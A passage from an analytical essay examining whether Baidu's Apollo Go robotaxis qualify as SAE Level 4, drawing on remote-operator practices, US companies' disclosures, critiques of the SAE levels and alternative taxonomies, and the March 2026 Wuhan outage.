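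Smith's "arguably" also reflects a disagreement about what counts as a minimal risk condition. His standard example is a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere outside an active lane, whereas SAE accepts a stop in the car's path in some circumstances.

Baidu does not seem to have replied to Smith in public, but it could reasonably defend its claim by citing J3016. SAE describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down on a campus and parks itself at the roadside, after which a remote driver takes it back to its yard. SAE also allows the maker of a Level 4 vehicle to let a remote driver perform the fallback when this is safe, and says that a human might temporarily drive an ADS-dedicated vehicle to deal with a system failure or a brief departure from its ODD. Film of a Baidu employee steering an RT6 out of trouble would therefore not refute the Level 4 claim. But in each of these cases, a Level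 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without the human.

The Level 4 claim sometimes reaches the public in a weaker form. CGTN (2024), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported the claim and explained Level 4 as operation without human intervention "in the majority of driving scenarios". If Baidu's system could perform the fallback in most scenarios but not all, SAE would classify it as Level 3.

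### Baidu's remote staff

Baidu has had remote drivers since before it carried customers in driverless cars. A blog post, *Apollo Robotaxi Without a Safety Driver Using its 5G-Powered ‘Remote Driving Service’* (2020), describes a system that lets a person miles away take over a robotaxi as if sitting behind the wheel. Baidu designed it for unexpected situations, such as a lane closed for construction or blocked by an obstacle. SAE uses nearly the same cases to illustrate remote assistance, but in Baidu's system the remote person drives the car.

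The staff also watch the cars. Sixth Tone's *On the Go*, an article about Apollo Go's safety operators in Wuhan, reports that some of them sit in the cars during tests while others work remotely, "providing real-time monitoring of all in-service robotaxis", and that operators issue remote commands when necessary to avoid obstacles or accidents. Taken literally, this could be a bigger problem for Baidu than Smith's argument. If the cars relied on people to notice hazards, a human would be doing part of the ordinary driving, and the system would be Level 2. But the article does not say that the cars depend on these commands, and a company can watch a Level 4 fleet as an extra precaution. The article also does not separate the operators' duties in testing from their duties in service.

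The explanatory notes to a draft industry standard for remote safety operators, 交通运输部科学研究院's *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范 编制说明* (2025), give a more precise list of duties. The publisher is a research institute of China's transport ministry. Its partners included 萝卜运力, whose name suggests it is the operating company of Apollo Go (萝卜快跑 in Chinese). An employee of that company worked on the chapter about operators' conduct on duty. The drafters also surveyed Baidu and three of its competitors.

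Before a shift, the operator takes an alcohol test and checks the remote driving console, the network and the vehicle. During normal operation, the operator watches the car and its surroundings. When something goes wrong, the operator reports it and, depending on the severity, takes over manually, pulls the car over or works with staff on the ground.

Pulling a car over after a fault is fallback, so the draft assigns a human a task that a Level 4 system must be able to perform itself. This is the best documentary support for the Level 3 view, but it does not prove it. The draft sets out what people must do without describing what the cars would do without them, and it covers several companies whose systems may differ. An operator might simply be pulling a car over before the ADS would have done so itself.

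The institute quotes a December 2023 ministry guide that requires at least one remote operator for every three vehicles. Under that rule, 1,000 cars on the road need at least 334 operators on duty. The guide's categories do not fit Baidu well. "Fully automated" taxis may use remote operators in designated areas with the city government's consent, but "highly automated" taxis must have a safety officer on board. SAE's 2021 name for Level 4 is "high" automation. CGTN, which also cites the one-to-three rule, reported that remote safety operators supervised Baidu's fully driverless cars in Wuhan.

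None of these accounts shows how many cars each Baidu operator actually handles or how often operators take over. Baidu's count of "fully driverless" kilometres doesn't provide this information either, because a remotely driven car also has an empty driver's seat.

Remote driving depends more on the network than remote advice does. A remote driver sees the road after a short delay, and the car receives each command after a further delay. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels five metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that research cited by a US senator's office suggests can make remote driving dangerous. When Baidu began its paid driverless service in Wuhan, the approved area had 321 kilometres of road, of which 106 had special 5G for low-latency remote work, according to the blog post *Baidu starts paid robotaxi service in China*. Baidu may have kept its first driverless cars to those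 106 kilometres, or it may have accepted an ordinary mobile connection elsewhere, in which case the cars had more need of a fallback that did not involve a remote driver.

### What American companies disclosed

More is known about remote staff in the United States, mainly because Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about them and all seven replied. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026, and that a Waymo executive told a Senate hearing the next day that some of its remote assistants were in the Philippines. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered Smith's question directly for the driverless-truck company Aurora, saying that if a remote specialist does not respond for any reason, the truck's safety should not be affected and the truck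 would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

The other companies replied in separate letters, and some were less specific.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | What it does without an answer or a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | No | Not given |
| Motional | No | Moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
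| Nuro | No | Comes to "a safe state" |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but a tool can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | No | Can pull over unaided |

These are the companies' own descriptions of what their vehicles are designed to do. Assigning a level depends on a description of the design, and five of the seven companies supplied at least a short one. Baidu could do the same without revealing much about its software.

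Tesla's arrangement is the closest to Baidu's. A remote operator may take direct control only as a last resort, starting from a standstill, to move a car that may be "in a compromising position". This need not make the system Level 3, since SAE's campus vehicle also has a remote driver after it has stopped. But it is unclear from Tesla's phrase whether the car had reached a minimal risk condition or had only stopped in a bad place.

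Waymo's tool raises a similar doubt, though on a smaller scale. A trained employee can prompt a car stopped in the lane of a high-speed road to creep forward at fixed steering angles until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo says in its letter that nobody has used the tool outside training. The tool still shows that Waymo has planned for a car that stops partly in a fast lane and does not clear it unaided.

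Waymo was otherwise the most open of the seven about its operation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles giving over 400,000 rides a week, or one person for roughly 43 vehicles. Even if all 70 were busy every minute of the week, they could give each ride less than two minutes of attention on average. Waymo adds in its letter that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. It also reports that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and considered, among other things, whether the work met the definition of remote assistance.

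The ratio is possible because Waymo's staff do not watch the cars. They answer a request and then return to a common pool. Continuous monitoring needs far more people. According to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time* (2025), one person can safely monitor up to five vehicles. NC State University's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers Who Operate ‘Driverless’* (2026) describes the difficulty of keeping such operators alert and having them watch several vehicles at once. China's one-to-three rule makes sense for operators who monitor and may have to drive, so it doesn't show that Chinese cars need more help than American ones.

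In its letter, Waymo contrasts itself with unnamed US and Chinese firms and says it has never used teleoperation because teleoperation is far more sensitive to delay than advice is. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, also lists 200 milliseconds for Nuro and a worst case of 500 for May Mobility. No research or federal standard has established how much delay is too much for advice.

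The same report criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their remote staff step in, which it presents as a measure of the cars' "true level of autonomy". That would be wrong if it meant the SAE level, because a car could ask for advice at every second junction and still be Level 4 if it waited safely each time, while a car that needed a remote driver to escape danger just once a year would be Level 3. The frequency would still help indicate how mature the technology is and how much it costs to run.

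The senator's office has a better point about remote advice. Every company assured the office that its ADS would reject dangerous suggestions, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A person who only advises the car can therefore cause a serious driving error. Because nobody steered the car remotely, the incident still counts as remote assistance and is not evidence against Level 4.

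### When many cars ask at once

A hypothetical company has 1,000 cars on the road, and each needs three minutes of human help every two hours. The fleet therefore occupies 1,000 × 3/120 = 25 people on average. Because requests sometimes bunch up by chance, the company puts 40 people on duty. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, more than 40 will need help at the same time only about one minute in 500.

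Then a shared fault, perhaps a bad map update, makes 100 cars request help at once. Because 25 of the staff are already busy, only 15 are free to respond, and 85 cars have to wait. If the staff take requests in order, the last of these cars waits more than six minutes. Ordinary requests keep arriving, so the backlog takes about 20 minutes to clear.

A car at 60 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre every minute, so it cannot carry on as before while it waits for a remote driver. If the ADS can bring the car to a safe stop, the wait inconveniences passengers and perhaps other traffic, but if the ADS relies on a remote driver to do that, 85 cars have nobody to perform their fallback.

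More staff would shorten the waits but not eliminate them. At China's minimum ratio the company would have 334 operators, more than enough for 100 extra requests. But if each operator were assigned three particular cars and the fault struck at random, about ten cars would still have to wait while their operator dealt with another. If the fault were in the communications link, none of the 334 could help. Experts suspected a break in communications after the Wuhan stoppage in March 2026, which affected as many as 100 Apollo Go cars, although the police had provisionally blamed a system malfunction (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

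A company that relies on remote drivers for fallback can make its service safer by hiring more of them and buying better connections, but the service still would not be Level 4, because a human would be performing the fallback. To reach Level 4, the company would have to change the cars so that each could stop safely without a remote driver.

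## The case that the levels are the wrong measure

Whether Apollo Go is Level 3 or Level 4 matters only if people can learn something they need to know from the level. Some engineers, lawyers and social scientists doubt that they can, and SAE is aware of the argument. *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* (2021), by SAE's editors in Mobility Engineering, called the classification "perpetually controversial".

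### Two Level 4 vehicles with little in common

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, social researchers who had spent three years working with and interviewing developers, used two systems that people describe as Level 4 to show how little the number conveys (Technology and Society, 2020). Waymo's Chrysler minivans drove on public roads in Arizona, while slow Westfield shuttles at London's Heathrow Airport ran on their own infrastructure, away from the public.

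Stayton and Stilgoe mainly object that the levels draw attention to a vehicle's independence and away from the things it depends on. London's Victoria Line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since it opened in 1987. Both use simple automation, which works because the tracks are closed to other traffic and everyone involved knows what the trains can do. A robotaxi also depends on its surroundings, including suitable roads, digital connections and fairly predictable cyclists and pedestrians. Stayton and Stilgoe want descriptions to begin with these conditions, and with who pays, who benefits and who decides. For Apollo Go, that would include the mobile network and the support centre in Wuhan, neither of which is apparent from "Level 4".

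SAE has a good answer to part of this, because the minivan and the shuttle share a level but have different usage specifications. But companies and journalists quote the level alone, and SAE cannot make anyone publish an ODD. Even a complete ODD would not cover everything Stayton and Stilgoe ask about, because a list of roads, speeds and weather does not identify who has to clear a stalled car from a junction.

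Stayton and Stilgoe also object to Level 5, calling an unconditional category "nonsensical" because every system works within constraints. SAE took most of its scheme from one that BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, published in 2013, and added Level 5 for systems without a limited ODD. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that he was not sure anyone would ever reach it. SAE's exceptions for floods, snowstorms and national borders make Level 5 less absurd than Stayton and Stilgoe suggest. Still, its place at the top of the list makes Level 4 look like an unfinished version of something better.

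### Numbers that look like a ladder

In section 8.3 of J3016, SAE International denies that the levels imply any hierarchy of "relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment". Brad Templeton, a longtime commentator on robotic cars, writes in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* that SAE added language of this kind partly at his urging, and he calls the change "Very good, but not enough." He points out that the first vehicle deployed commercially was the Navia, a slow shuttle with no driver controls, which would count as Level 4. Companies did not have to go through Levels 2 and 3 first.

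Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, repeats that SAE never intended the levels as a deployment path, though many people still read them that way. In November 2022, after the robotaxi company Argo AI closed, he had predicted that carmakers would keep describing their plans as a progression from Level 2 to 3 to 4. He and SAE both blame readers for treating the levels as a sequence.

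*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the blame on the level numbers themselves. Two of the five researchers work for BASt and the Dutch vehicle authority, so the criticism comes partly from insiders. The researchers held a three-hour workshop with seven experts from universities, government bodies and the car industry, and also looked at media coverage and owners' manuals. They concluded that the levels are formally nominal categories but that people use them as a ranking. The manuals they examined for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, used brand names instead of levels. Policymakers tended to switch to specific features and requirements when they drafted rules. Seven volunteers at one European workshop are too few to show how common these habits are, but the manuals are direct evidence that manufacturers leave out the levels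 when they instruct drivers.

The levels are probably not purely nominal either. Numbers on football shirts are nominal because a team could shuffle them without losing any information, but shuffling the SAE levels would lose their order. At each step from 0 to 5, the system either takes over more of the human's work or has fewer limits on where it can do that work, and it keeps everything it took over at lower levels. SAE International relies on this order. It mentions cars that a person can also drive "at any lower level", and its list of changes to the German scheme includes distinctions that allow a "step-wise progression through the levels".

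The levels are therefore ordered by how much of the human's role the design removes, not by quality. But SAE's critics are right that a disclaimer on page 36 of a 41-page document will not stop people from thinking that Level 4 is better than Level 3. The new descriptors in the September 2026 edition give the critics part of what they want, but the edition kept the numbers. Kim and colleagues had suggested in January that a future taxonomy might drop the numbers as well.

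Section 8.3 also forbids fractional levels such as 2.5 and 4.7. This is useful in assessing Apollo Go, because Baidu cannot settle doubts about its remote drivers by calling the cars "almost Level 4". Koopman wants an exception for "Level 2+", which he would define as a Level 2 feature that can also change roads at an intersection or interchange. A car that keeps to one road, even if it changes lanes, would stay at Level 2. Regulators would treat Level 2+ like Level 3, because he says people stop paying attention when a car drives itself almost perfectly for hours.

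SAE bans fractional levels on the grounds that they blur who has to do what, but that reason does not quite apply to this proposal. A Level 2+ driver would have the same duty as any other Level 2 driver. Koopman argues that the duty becomes much harder to perform, and SAE does not classify features by how hard the human's job is.

### When the Level 3 user does not answer

Another objection concerns Level 3, where Apollo Go would belong if its cars depended on remote drivers for fallback. One critic is Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978, according to *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020). He and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticized the definition of Level 3 in the 2016 edition of J3016, and Kim and colleagues cite that critique in their review of alternatives.

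Under the 2016 definition, the system asks the user to take over and disengages after a suitable time. Inagaki and Sheridan compared this with a system that keeps driving until the user has actually taken over, and otherwise tries to stop safely. Let *p* be the probability that the user takes over in time and *a* the benefit if that happens. Let *b* be the benefit if the system performs the fallback, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. The expected values are:

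- system disengages at the deadline: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- system keeps driving: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The design that keeps driving is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever the user might not respond. Suppose that 98 users in 100 take over, and that *a* is 10, *b* is 5 and *c* is 1,000. The expected value is then −10.2 for the design that disengages and 9.9 for the one that keeps driving. The ranking doesn't depend on these invented numbers.

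Inagaki and Sheridan argued that the better design fit no existing level, because at Level 3 the user was supposed to perform the fallback and at Level 4 nobody has to respond to a request. They proposed either adding a level between the two, using the 2014 edition's "High Automation", or rewriting Level 3 so that the system could act when the user did not.

The 2021 edition addresses the classification problem, because its Level 3 includes systems that perform the fallback in some cases but not all. However, SAE International allows, but does not require, a Level 3 system to protect an unresponsive user, and it puts the failure mitigation strategy outside the taxonomy. Two Level 3 cars can therefore behave very differently when the user does not respond. If Smith's suspicion about Apollo Go proved correct, a passenger would still not know from "Level 3" what the car does when no remote driver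 responds.

### A label without a safety requirement

Koopman's broadest criticism is that people use J3016 for a purpose SAE never intended. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he argues that a car that meets only the minimum definition of Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be safe. He later noted, as an example, that a Level 2 feature meant for divided highways does not have to refuse to engage on other roads. He concludes that no government should write the levels into its safety regulations.

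SAE's standard reply is that J3016 imposes no requirements. This concedes the point, since Koopman is complaining that people take the levels for something more. SAE could better defend its own conduct by pointing out that a lawmaker who uses the levels as it suggests, to decide which vehicles a rule covers, still has to write the safety requirements.

Canellas and Haga, who studied how people work with automation in aviation and the military, also criticize the levels for dividing the driving between person and machine without specifying how the two should work together. They ask the reader to imagine a two-person team in which only one member has the instructions. The other may have to finish the job at any moment, without notice, and will take all the blame if it fails. A Level 2 driver is in roughly this position, and Canellas and Haga cite research going back to the 1950s to show that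 people cannot monitor a machine attentively for long. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) makes the same criticism, noting that J3016 clarifies who is primarily responsible for the vehicle but does not detail how the human and the system should interact in real time.

This research matters a good deal for a safety operator who spends a shift watching a car that seldom makes mistakes, and perhaps for remote staff watching several cars. It hardly applies to a passenger riding alone in an Apollo Go car, who has nothing to monitor.

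*From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) lists several well-known problems with the levels, including the unresponsive Level 3 user, but still calls them "a very solid basis" that engineers should improve rather than replace.

### Koopman and Widen's categories

Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, proposed sorting cars by how people use them. He offered his categories as a complement to the engineering use of SAE levels. There are four, which autoevolution's *AV Safety Expert Proposes a New Classification for Autonomy Levels* lists under these names:

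- **Driver assistance:** a licensed human drives, with help from the car.
- **Supervised automation:** the car drives, and a human watches it and intervenes.
- **Autonomous operation:** there is no human driver.
- **Vehicle testing:** a trained safety driver prevents dangerous behaviour and sometimes does the driving.

Under the scheme, a car's category depends on what the people in and around it are doing today. If a trained person is there to catch the mistakes of a system under development, the category is vehicle testing, even if the company intends to remove that person next month. SAE, by contrast, would assign the level based on the company's intention.

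Koopman and Widen, who had used J3016's design-intent rule against Tesla, later based rules for legal responsibility on a similar set of modes. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) names the modes conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing. The rules need a legal fiction, the "computer driver", which a court would hold to the same standard of care as a human driver. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) explains that the standard is that of a reasonable driver, not an average one, and that the manufacturer would be liable for the computer driver's negligence.

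The difficult cases arise in supervisory mode, when responsibility passes from computer to human. Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, propose a period during the takeover in which the law could not treat the human as at fault. The human would also have to intervene when a reasonable person would know it was necessary, and the car would need effective driver monitoring. These rules address liability, which SAE deliberately leaves alone. Where a legislature adopted them, they would give an injured pedestrian a much clearer idea of whom to sue than the car's SAE level could.

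### Mobileye's eyes, hands and driver

Mobileye makes driver assistance and automated driving systems. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, think that J3016 served engineers well in 2014 but does not describe products clearly to the people who buy them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2023), in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether the driver must watch the road, whether the driver must hold the wheel, whether there is a driver at all and whether the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. They arrive at four categories:

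- **Eyes-on/hands-on:** the human drives while the system helps and occasionally intervenes.
- **Eyes-on/hands-off:** the system drives within an ODD while the human supervises, with a camera or similar device checking that the human stays alert.
- **Eyes-off/hands-off:** the human can do something else. If the human does not take over when the ODD ends, the car stops safely on the shoulder.
- **No driver:** a remote operator replaces the person in the driver's seat, but only for situations that do not threaten safety, such as a deadlock or a police officer directing traffic.

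Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz call the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 unnecessary, and the scheme removes it. They say J3016 lets Level 3 cars halt in their lane instead of making a full safe-stop manoeuvre, and they consider such a halt unsafe. SAE could reply that the halt is a failure mitigation strategy and not a fallback. But Mobileye's requirement is also stricter than Level 4. SAE allows a Level 4 car to stop in place in some circumstances, while they want an eyes-off car to reach the shoulder without blocking traffic. They were thinking mainly of motorways, and a city street may have no shoulder.

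Mobileye has a commercial interest in this scheme. It sells an eyes-on/hands-off system called SuperVision and says it coined "Level 2+", so the scheme gives its product a category of its own. Even Mobileye still uses the SAE levels. Its *Hands-off/eyes-off autonomy and what it means for automakers* (2025) equates eyes-off driving with Level 3 and describes a driver who must be ready to take back control, which brings back much of the ambiguity that the 2023 scheme was meant to remove.

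### Two Apollo Go taxis

Two RT6 taxis with identical software would have the same SAE level because their design is the same. This would be true even if one had a safety operator behind the wheel and the other had an empty driver's seat, a passenger in the back and a remote driver available in the support centre.

| Scheme | Empty seat, remote driver available | Safety operator at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
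| SAE International | Level 4, or Level 3 if fallback relies on the remote driver | The same level |
| Koopman | Autonomous operation, at least until someone drives remotely | Vehicle testing |
| Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz | No driver, if remote staff handle only non-safety situations | Eyes-on, with hands on or off |
| Kim and colleagues | Unsupervised automation, unless remote monitoring counts as supervision | Supervised automation |

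The main advantage of the alternatives is that they all distinguish the taxi with a safety driver from the one without. City officials who hear "Level 4" for both might not realise that one still relies on a human as the final safeguard. Stayton and Stilgoe make this point when they write that developers who use safety drivers are testing Level 4 "in effect, at Level Three". SAE's design-intent rule contradicts them, and Level 3 is the wrong number anyway, because an operator who must watch the road the whole time is doing the work of a Level 2 driver. But they are right that complacency and botched handovers are risks in the staffed taxi now, whatever Baidu plans for it later.

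Koopman's category is the most informative for the staffed taxi because it identifies the operator as a trained tester. Mobileye's scheme, which is for consumer cars, puts that operator in the same category as a private owner using SuperVision. Koopman regards supervising a driver assistance product and being an untrained test driver as completely different situations, and a category that covers both cannot distinguish them.

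A taxi with an empty driver's seat is harder for every scheme to classify, because of the remote driver. Mobileye's "no driver" category fits if Baidu's remote staff only free stuck cars that are already safe, but not if they also rescue cars from danger. Mobileye has no other category for a car that nobody on board can drive. Kim and colleagues suggest "supervised" and "unsupervised" automation as plain labels for the public, but which one fits depends on whether the cars need the remote monitoring that Sixth Tone described.

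Widen and Koopman's liability rules work reasonably well here, with some adaptation. Their 2023 article concerns the human occupant of a car, and they hoped American state legislatures would adopt the rules, which have no force in Wuhan. If a court applied them, the computer driver would owe the duty of care until a remote driver took over. The moment of handover would matter less to a crash victim than it does with a privately owned car, because Baidu supplies the computer driver and employs the remote one.

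Simpler schemes can help too. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* reduces a person's role to "driving" or "riding". In both taxis, the passengers are riding and the safety operator is driving, and passengers need to know about that much. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* keeps the SAE levels for features but sorts trips by what "you" will have to do. It separates trips on which you must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from those on which you must do so "in order to reach your destination". Applied to the remote driver, this distinction is very nearly Smith's test of whether Apollo Go is Level 3 or Level 4, and it uses no technical terms.

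The alternatives also lose information. Koopman's "autonomous operation" category covers both a campus shuttle and a citywide robotaxi, which is the same weakness Stayton and Stilgoe found in Level 4. It also lacks SAE's instruction to state the ODD. "Vehicle testing" does not distinguish a prototype robotaxi from a prototype driver assistance system. A label based on current use is also a poor way for engineers to specify what they are building, because it changes when the vehicle's staffing changes.

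Kim and colleagues propose describing a system's capability and ODD separately from the human's role, though they admit that devising a clearly better taxonomy is "far from straightforward". Baidu could do something similar without waiting for a new standard. It would give the SAE level and the ODD for both taxis. For the staffed taxi, it would add that a trained operator is watching the road. For the taxi with the empty seat, it would specify what the remote driver does and what the car does if the remote driver is unavailable.

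## What counts as a safe stop, and what happened in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars across Wuhan stopped in the road, some for close to two hours. The stoppage is the best public evidence of how the cars handle failures, which is where Levels 3 and 4 differ. The cars stopped with nobody at the wheel, as a Level 4 car must be able to do. But Level 4 also requires the system to reach a minimal risk condition, and some of the cars stopped in the middle of elevated expressways.

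### The night of 31 March

According to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., and officers went out with Apollo Go staff. TechNode describes cars in fast lanes and in the centre of elevated roads, with hazard lights flashing. AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Wuhan's ring roads are elevated and have no traffic lights, so that traffic can move quickly.

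Nobody has published an exact count of the stopped cars. The police statement gave no number, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). The usual figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). AP attributes "more than 100" to the police statement, which seems to be a mistake. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100 without citing a source. Baidu had hundreds of cars in Wuhan, so much of the fleet may have kept running, but Baidu has not disclosed how many were on the road that evening.

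One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. He told Jiemian News that a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer his repeated calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after a response came through its SOS system.

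Another passenger had an easier time. The car drove jerkily from the start, then turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The passenger then opened the door and walked away. This account, originally from Red Star News, appears in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the service's later return to Wuhan.

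Other people had trouble getting help. ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes someone whose SOS calls kept cutting off and who rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. A passenger quoted in Information Age's *system malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (2026) reached customer service repeatedly and was told each time that a specialist was on the way. Baidu's system cancelled the order some time after 10:30 p.m., while the passenger was still on an overpass among dump trucks.

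The police reported no injuries. Wang reports that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but those on the elevated roads had to choose between staying in a stopped car that might be hit and walking across an expressway at night.

### The official finding and the lost connection

The only official finding so far is the police's preliminary one of a "system failure". That could mean a fault in the cars' computers, Baidu's servers or the connection between them. According to FintecDaily, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters on 2 April that the authorities had begun to investigate the root cause and would publish their conclusions and the corrections Baidu made.

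Neither Baidu nor the government appears to have disclosed details of what caused the Wuhan failure. They had not done so by late July, according to Bloomberg's report in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In early September, Baidu had still not explained the failure or its fixes, according to FintecDaily. A long Huxiu article of 27 November about the Wuhan business gives no cause either.

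The Chinese press mostly attributes the stops to a lost connection to the cloud, the remote servers that the cars communicate with. ifeng calls the event a cloud system failure. 数智研究社 states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and that this triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Neither gives evidence. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, was more cautious, telling Jiemian News that the simultaneous stops made a communication breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software.

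Zhu's reasoning is sensible but not conclusive, because a bad software update could also stop many cars at once. The statements about a network problem are better evidence than outside guesses because they came from Baidu's own voice message and support staff. However, at least one screen displayed the driving system as the cause. If the network was at fault, the problem was probably in Baidu's servers rather than the city's mobile network, since some passengers reached an agent within seconds. A fault in Baidu's servers is the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from a handful of passengers' accounts.

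An unnamed industry insider told The Paper that the cars had probably met something unexpected and triggered a safety self-check. FintecDaily repeats this account, in which the cars stopped deliberately as a precaution. The insider was defending Baidu, but whether the stops were deliberate matters a great deal for the Level 4 claim.

### From one city to a national freeze

Apollo Go's customer service at first told Jiemian News that the Wuhan service had resumed, but on 1 April it confirmed that service was suspended across the city. Cars in several other places also stopped running while Baidu made corrections, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), an article about Wuhan residents who wanted the service back.

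The outage soon affected Baidu's competitors too. In April, three national agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own operations. China also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

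Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for its report of the freeze, which Reuters could not immediately verify (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). But Huxiu cites separate reporting by Caixin that regulators ordered the industry to review itself and that several companies slowed their expansion. The freeze was at least the second connected to Baidu. Regulators had stopped approvals for several months in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

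Apollo Go resumed service in other cities before Wuhan. By late June it was operating normally in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing or Hefei, according to 王. In Wuhan, residents found rows of the cars in car parks under sunshades. The app still listed the city as open and let people order a car, but then showed that none was available.

The national review ended in late June, and by late July some cities had resumed issuing permits, according to Bloomberg's second report. One of the first went to Momenta, another Chinese company, for trials in Shenzhen. People in Wuhan had been posting pictures of Apollo Go cars on the road since early July, some with safety drivers inside.

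In early August, people could order rides again in three outer districts of Wuhan, ifeng reported. FintecDaily found that customers in the city's economic development zone completed trips, while those in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car. In November, local authorities told residents that Apollo Go was running road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial service. This seems inconsistent with the August rides, unless the authorities count those rides as part of the tests or the service has since shrunk again.

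Baidu also added a risk notice to the Apollo Go app on 18 August, according to FintecDaily. The notice describes the technology as still in testing and lists network faults and communication interruptions among the known risks, which customers accept when they order a ride. This means that Baidu regards a lost connection as possible in ordinary service, though the notice is not an admission about March.

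### Two ways to stop in a lane

Under J3016, a driverless car that stops in its lane may have performed the fallback. If the ADS has failed, the car may instead have used a failure mitigation strategy, which SAE International calls "a vehicle function (not an ADS function)". In both cases, a passer-by would see a stationary car with flashing lights.

Under SAE's definition, the ADS may reach a minimal risk condition by stopping the car "within its current travel path", moving it out of the active lane or even returning it to its depot. The right choice depends on the type and extent of the failure, the ODD and the conditions at the time. During the fallback, the ADS may drive at a reduced speed and continue for a while outside its ODD. A car can therefore still reach the roadside after losing something it needs for normal service.

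SAE's example for fast roads is less permissive. In it, a Level 4 feature designed for high-speed freeway driving has a failure and "automatically removes the vehicle from active lanes of traffic" before stopping. SAE doesn't state that every freeway stop must happen this way, but it gives no example of a car reaching a minimal risk condition in a live freeway lane.

In another passage, SAE seems to distinguish a stop in the lane from a minimal risk condition. In its example, a passenger pulls an emergency lever in a car that people cannot drive. The ADS would then either achieve a minimal risk condition, for instance if there is a shoulder beside the car, or "execute a stop-in-path maneuver". If a stop in the path always counted as a minimal risk condition, SAE would not have needed to list it as an alternative.

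Section 8.6 of J3016 mostly distinguishes fallback from failure mitigation. When a "rare, catastrophic" failure has disabled a Level 4 ADS, the vehicle may make a controlled stop "wherever the vehicle happens to be", but SAE does not count that as a minimal risk condition.

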